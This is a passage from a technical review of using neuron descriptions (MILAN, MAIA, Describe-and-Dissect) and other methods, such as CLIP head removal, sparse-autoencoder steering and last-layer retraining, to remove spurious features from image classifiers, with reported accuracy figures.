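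The researchers left MILAN out of the study with human raters because of these results, so human raters did not check its place in this ranking. The figure for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, deserves less weight because MILAN needs a map of activations over the image. The transformer neurons in this test give only one number per image, which the researchers had to spread over an artificial map. The winning method also used SigLIP to help find its labels, which affects its lead over the others more than it affects MILAN's position at the bottom.

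### Descriptions that mention text

None of these evaluations gives a separate accuracy figure for MILAN descriptions that mention text. They average over all kinds of neurons, and accuracy for text could easily be higher or lower than that average. Lettering is distinctive and easy to name, which should help, but it can also appear in a neuron's top images by coincidence.

The only direct evidence is anecdotal. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a human description and MILAN's description for each of 18 randomly chosen neurons, and MILAN's descriptions mention text for two of them. For one, the person wrote "red-orange text and objects" and MILAN produced "red colored object with text", a good match. For the other, the person wrote "sign or monument, keyboard", and MILAN produced "sewer cover" followed by "text on a sign" repeated several times. Signs and keyboards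 carry lettering, so the second description may be partly right, but the person did not think text was what the images had in common.

The filter's accuracy depends on how often MILAN mentions text for neurons that respond to it and how often it does so for neurons that don't. Nobody has published either rate. An example with invented numbers shows why the second rate matters so much. Suppose that 200 of the 1,024 neurons in the pruned classifier respond to text and that MILAN mentions text for 80 per cent of them, which is 160. If it also mentions text for 17 per cent of the other 824, that adds 140. The filter would then select 300 neurons, as it did in the experiment, but almost half of them would not respond to text.

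## Later attempts to remove spurious features using neuron descriptions, 2024 to 2026

A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no replication of the 2022 pruning experiment, by Hernandez and colleagues or by anyone else, so the evidence for the 4.9-point gain in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* still comes from a single trained network. Two groups have used neuron descriptions to decide which parts of other classifiers to keep or delete. Several have made CLIP less sensitive to written text by editing parts of the model, but they did not use descriptions to find those parts.

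### MAIA and the dog classifier

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest later test. Four of the researchers, including Hernandez, had also worked on MILAN. Their agent, MAIA, runs experiments on neurons and is built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both images and text. They compared MAIA with MILAN.

The classifier was again a ResNet18, but it was trained on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed appears against one kind of background, such as beach, jungle or snow. The test images pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that relies on the background tends to misclassify them.

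The last layer before the output has 512 neurons. The researchers narrowed these to 50 by fitting a new linear classifier to held-out images with the same pairings as the training data. The fit included an ℓ1 penalty, which means that it minimised

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

This penalty pushes the weights of less useful neurons to exactly zero, and the researchers adjusted λ until 50 neurons remained in use.

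Next, the researchers used each method to choose which of the 50 neurons to keep. They picked out by hand the 23 whose MILAN descriptions concerned dogs and not backgrounds. They did the same with descriptions that GPT-4V wrote from each neuron's top images, and again kept 23. MAIA ran its experiments and classified each neuron as "selective" or "spurious". It classified 22 as selective, meaning that they responded to only one breed and did so across different backgrounds. The researchers then fitted a new classifier to each selection without the penalty, still using only the unbalanced held-out images, in which the background helps to predict the breed.

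For comparison, they also fitted classifiers to small balanced sets of 320 images, in which no background favours any breed.

| Neurons used | Number | Images used for fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | Unbalanced | 73.1% |
| Pool chosen by ℓ1 penalty | 50 | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the pool | 22 | Unbalanced | 70.5% (± 5) |
| Stronger ℓ1 penalty | 22 | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
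| MILAN descriptions | 23 | Unbalanced | 78.6% |
| GPT-4V descriptions | 23 | Unbalanced | 69.0% |
| MAIA experiments | 22 | Unbalanced | 83.7% |
| ℓ1 penalty tuned for accuracy | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

MILAN's selection scored 5.5 points higher than the original model, but 4.8 of those points came from narrowing 512 neurons to 50 and refitting, which didn't use the descriptions. MILAN's selection scored only 0.7 points higher than the full pool of 50, while MAIA's scored 5.8 points higher.

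Comparing MILAN's set with the pool may slightly understate how well MILAN did, because using fewer neurons usually lowered accuracy here. Random sets of 22 neurons averaged 70.5 per cent over 100 draws. If the ± 5 is the standard deviation across those draws, MILAN's set is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and roughly one random set in twenty would do as well. MAIA's set would be about 2.6 above, and fewer than one random set in a hundred would match it. So MILAN's descriptions probably carried some useful information, but the evidence is weak.

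Surprisingly, the GPT-4V selection scored 9.6 points below MILAN's and slightly below the random average, even though newer captioning models generally describe a neuron's top images better than MILAN does. Since each score comes from one selection on one network, chance could explain much of the gap. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that better captions alone would make description-based editing work.

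A likely reason is that top images from unbalanced data can't distinguish a neuron that detects a breed from one that detects the breed's usual background. If nearly every corgi in the data stands on a beach, a neuron that detects corgis and a neuron that detects sand will have similar top images. The masks help, but they are coarse because the last layer's activation map in a standard ResNet18 has only 7 by 7 positions. The caption "dogs" would also pass the manual filter if the neuron responded to several breeds, or to one breed only in its usual setting. MAIA could check such cases by generating images of each breed against several backgrounds.

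Some of MAIA's advantage may be specific to this dataset. The Spawrious images were generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA generated its test images with version 1.5, so they probably looked much like the classifier's training images. MAIA's instructions also listed the breeds and backgrounds in the training data, though not which breeds were paired with which backgrounds. Its experiments would probably be less informative on unfamiliar kinds of photographs without such a list.

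The 0.7 points here and the 4.9 points from 2022 measure different things. The spurious feature here was a background instead of written text, and the researchers edited only the last layer, whereas the 2022 neurons came from five depths in the network. They also selected neurons to keep instead of neurons to delete, so this procedure removes a neuron with a vague description such as "similar patterns", while the 2022 procedure keeps it. The new classifier's weights could also adjust to the remaining neurons, whereas in 2022 all the other weights stayed as they were.

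However, each experiment includes a selection made without descriptions. MILAN's advantage over that selection was about four points in 2022 and between 0.7 and 8 points here, depending on whether MILAN is compared with the whole pool or with random sets of about the same size.

### Descriptions and what the classifier uses

Even a correct description of a neuron doesn't cover what later layers do with its output, and a pruning test on satellite images shows how much this can matter. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) applied their method, Describe-and-Dissect, to a ResNet50 trained on EuroSAT, which has ten classes of land cover such as forest, river and highway. They found the most common descriptions in the last group of layers and deleted all the neurons that shared one of these descriptions.

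The most common description was "fishing", which applied to 41.65 per cent of the neurons. A standard ResNet50 has 2,048 channels at that point, so this is 853 of them. Deleting them all left average accuracy at 95.26 per cent and the accuracy for each of the ten classes unchanged to two decimal places. Deleting the 29.74 per cent (609 neurons) whose descriptions mentioned "pink" or "purple" lowered the average to 24.33 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero for six classes, including forest and residential areas, but only from 95 to 88.33 per cent for annual crops.

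The neurons described as "fishing" made no difference, although anyone checking the descriptions for suspicious features would surely have picked them out, since fishing has nothing to do with classifying land from above. The images used to describe them may explain why. Bai and colleagues took top images from EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden combined, and the last two are mostly ordinary photographs. A neuron could respond to fishing scenes in those photographs and hardly ever fire on a satellite image. Alternatively, many of the 853 neurons may never fire at all. Their top images would then be arbitrary, perhaps the same set each time, which would explain why so many neurons share a description.

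Bai and colleagues conclude that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the six classes whose accuracy fell to zero. The drop shows that the network needed those neurons, but not that the colors are spurious features, because deleting neurons that respond to genuine features of forests would also lower accuracy on forests. To show that a feature is spurious, they would have needed images in which it is no longer correlated with the class, like the adversarial test set of 2022. They also don't report the effect of deleting 609 random neurons, which might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

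They did include a random control in another experiment, on a ResNet18 that converts aerial photographs into features for a separate crop classifier. They deleted neurons whose descriptions resembled no other neuron's, one layer at a time, and retrained the crop classifier after each deletion. Removing 59 per cent of the neurons in one layer raised accuracy from 71.6 to 72.0 per cent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 70.0. Across five layers, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher after pruning by description than after random pruning. Descriptions can therefore help find neurons that a network doesn't need, which is a different task from finding neurons that make it rely on spurious features.

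### Removing text-reading parts of CLIP

For written text in particular, the most effective recent edits switch off components chosen by measuring their response to text, rather than by using descriptions. Most of this work concerns versions of CLIP built on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. An additional list, the class token, becomes the network's summary of the image. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token. Each head gives every patch a weight, its "attention", and copies information in proportion to these weights.

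Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

score(head) = sum over images of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

They then removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by zeroing what each head adds to the class token. They skipped any head whose removal didn't improve accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images would have fallen by a full point, or after ten skips in a row. This order is nearly the reverse of the one used in 2022, which left the most influential text neurons until last. They removed between 8 and 29 heads per model, at most a tenth of the total.

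The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for five sizes of CLIP. It includes a much simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues also tried, in which a text detector finds and blurs any writing in the image before CLIP processes it.

| CLIP model | Ordinary images | With misleading text | Heads removed | Text blurred | Share of loss recovered by removing heads | Share recovered by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
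| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 73% | 79% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 73% | 83% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 72% | 87% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 60% | 90% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 72% | 82% |

Removing heads recovered 60 to 73 per cent of the accuracy lost to misleading text, compared with at most 44 per cent in the 2022 experiment. The networks and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using labelled images containing misleading text, which a MILAN user would not need. Accuracy on ordinary images rose or fell by less than one percentage point.

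The edited models lost between 8 and 30 points on a test of reading single words, as one would expect if the models had used the removed heads to read text. Hufe and colleagues warn against using the edited models where text is useful.

Blurring did better than removing heads on all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points. It requires running a text detector on every image, while removing heads adds no further computation once done. Still, editing the network isn't obviously the best choice for someone who only wants fewer mistakes and knows that text causes them.

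Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the heads without class labels. They trained a second network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any image. The images that most strongly activate an object feature look alike, while those that most strongly activate a text feature may share only writing. The researchers therefore scored each feature by the average similarity of its top images and marked heads with low scores as responding to text. They also scored how strongly patches with added text activated each feature.

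Using this second score, they raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 55.1 to 70.8 per cent on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading handwritten notes. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5 to 81.1 per cent. In the same comparison, Hufe and colleagues' method reached 66.1 per cent on RTA-100 and 81.3 per cent on ordinary images.

Other researchers have edited features instead of whole heads. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 49,152. They compared each feature's average activation on images with and without added text, then set to zero the 495 features (about 1 per cent) most closely tied to text. Accuracy rose from 66 to 72 per cent on RTA-100 and from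 54 to 79 per cent on a smaller set by Materzyńska and colleagues, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports both accuracy and the share of attacks that succeed. Adjusting the pathways that carry text through a vision transformer lowered this share from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent for large text and from 39.4 to 1.6 per cent for small text, but modestly reduced accuracy on clean images.

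### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer leaves all the neurons in place and changes how the classifier weighs them. Deep Feature Reweighting (2023) does this with a small set of images in which the spurious feature is equally common in every class. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced it on two datasets. In one, Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. The other contains photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

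Accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent, and overall accuracy also rose. On the skin images, accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. The trade-off was worse there, since accuracy for benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent and average accuracy fell from 90.1 to 87.4 per cent.

These gains are much larger than MILAN's, and the Spawrious experiment allows a more direct comparison. With 320 balanced images, a retrained last layer using 22 neurons reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, 2.8 points more than with MAIA's selection and 7.9 more than with MILAN's. Descriptions are therefore most useful where nobody can collect or make balanced images. They are less useful for spurious text, because anyone can make balanced images by adding random words to photographs.

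Retraining also prunes the classifier in practice. Le and colleagues found that it set 65 per cent of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96 per cent on the skin images. In the skin classifier, some neurons responded only to the coloured patches and some only to the lesion, and retraining handled both kinds well. Others responded to both. One of these responded to the centre of the lesion when no patch was present, but to the patch when there was one. Retraining kept some of these mixed neurons, so the classifier still partly relied on patches. The researchers show selected activation maps but don't count the mixed neurons, and they acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

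Mixed neurons are a more serious problem for deletion, because deleting one removes both of its features. A single description may also fail to reveal the mixture. For example, *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) examines a ResNet18 neuron that responds to spiders among other things, although the images that activated it most did not show this.

Breaking neurons into finer features helps somewhat. Joseph and colleagues compared deleting CLIP's neurons with deleting sparse-autoencoder features, choosing both by how much more active they were when the spurious feature was present. On Waterbirds, they measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst. Deleting neurons left this accuracy at 22.4 per cent, whichever layer they were in, while deleting features raised it to 24.6 per cent at best. When they allowed accuracy on the other combinations to fall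 by up to four points, deleting features raised it to 36.6 per cent. Backgrounds thus seem harder to remove than text, perhaps because they are spread over more of the image and the network.

Ju and colleagues propose changing the connection between a neuron and one class instead of deleting the neuron. In their example, photographs of fireboats often include a jet of water, so a classifier may treat the jet as evidence of a fireboat even when no boat is present. Weakening the link from the water-jet neuron to "fireboat" still lets the classifier use the neuron for classes where water is good evidence. This works only for neurons that feed directly into the output, and in a standard ResNet18, half of the 1,024 neurons that MILAN described in 2022 would be in earlier layers.
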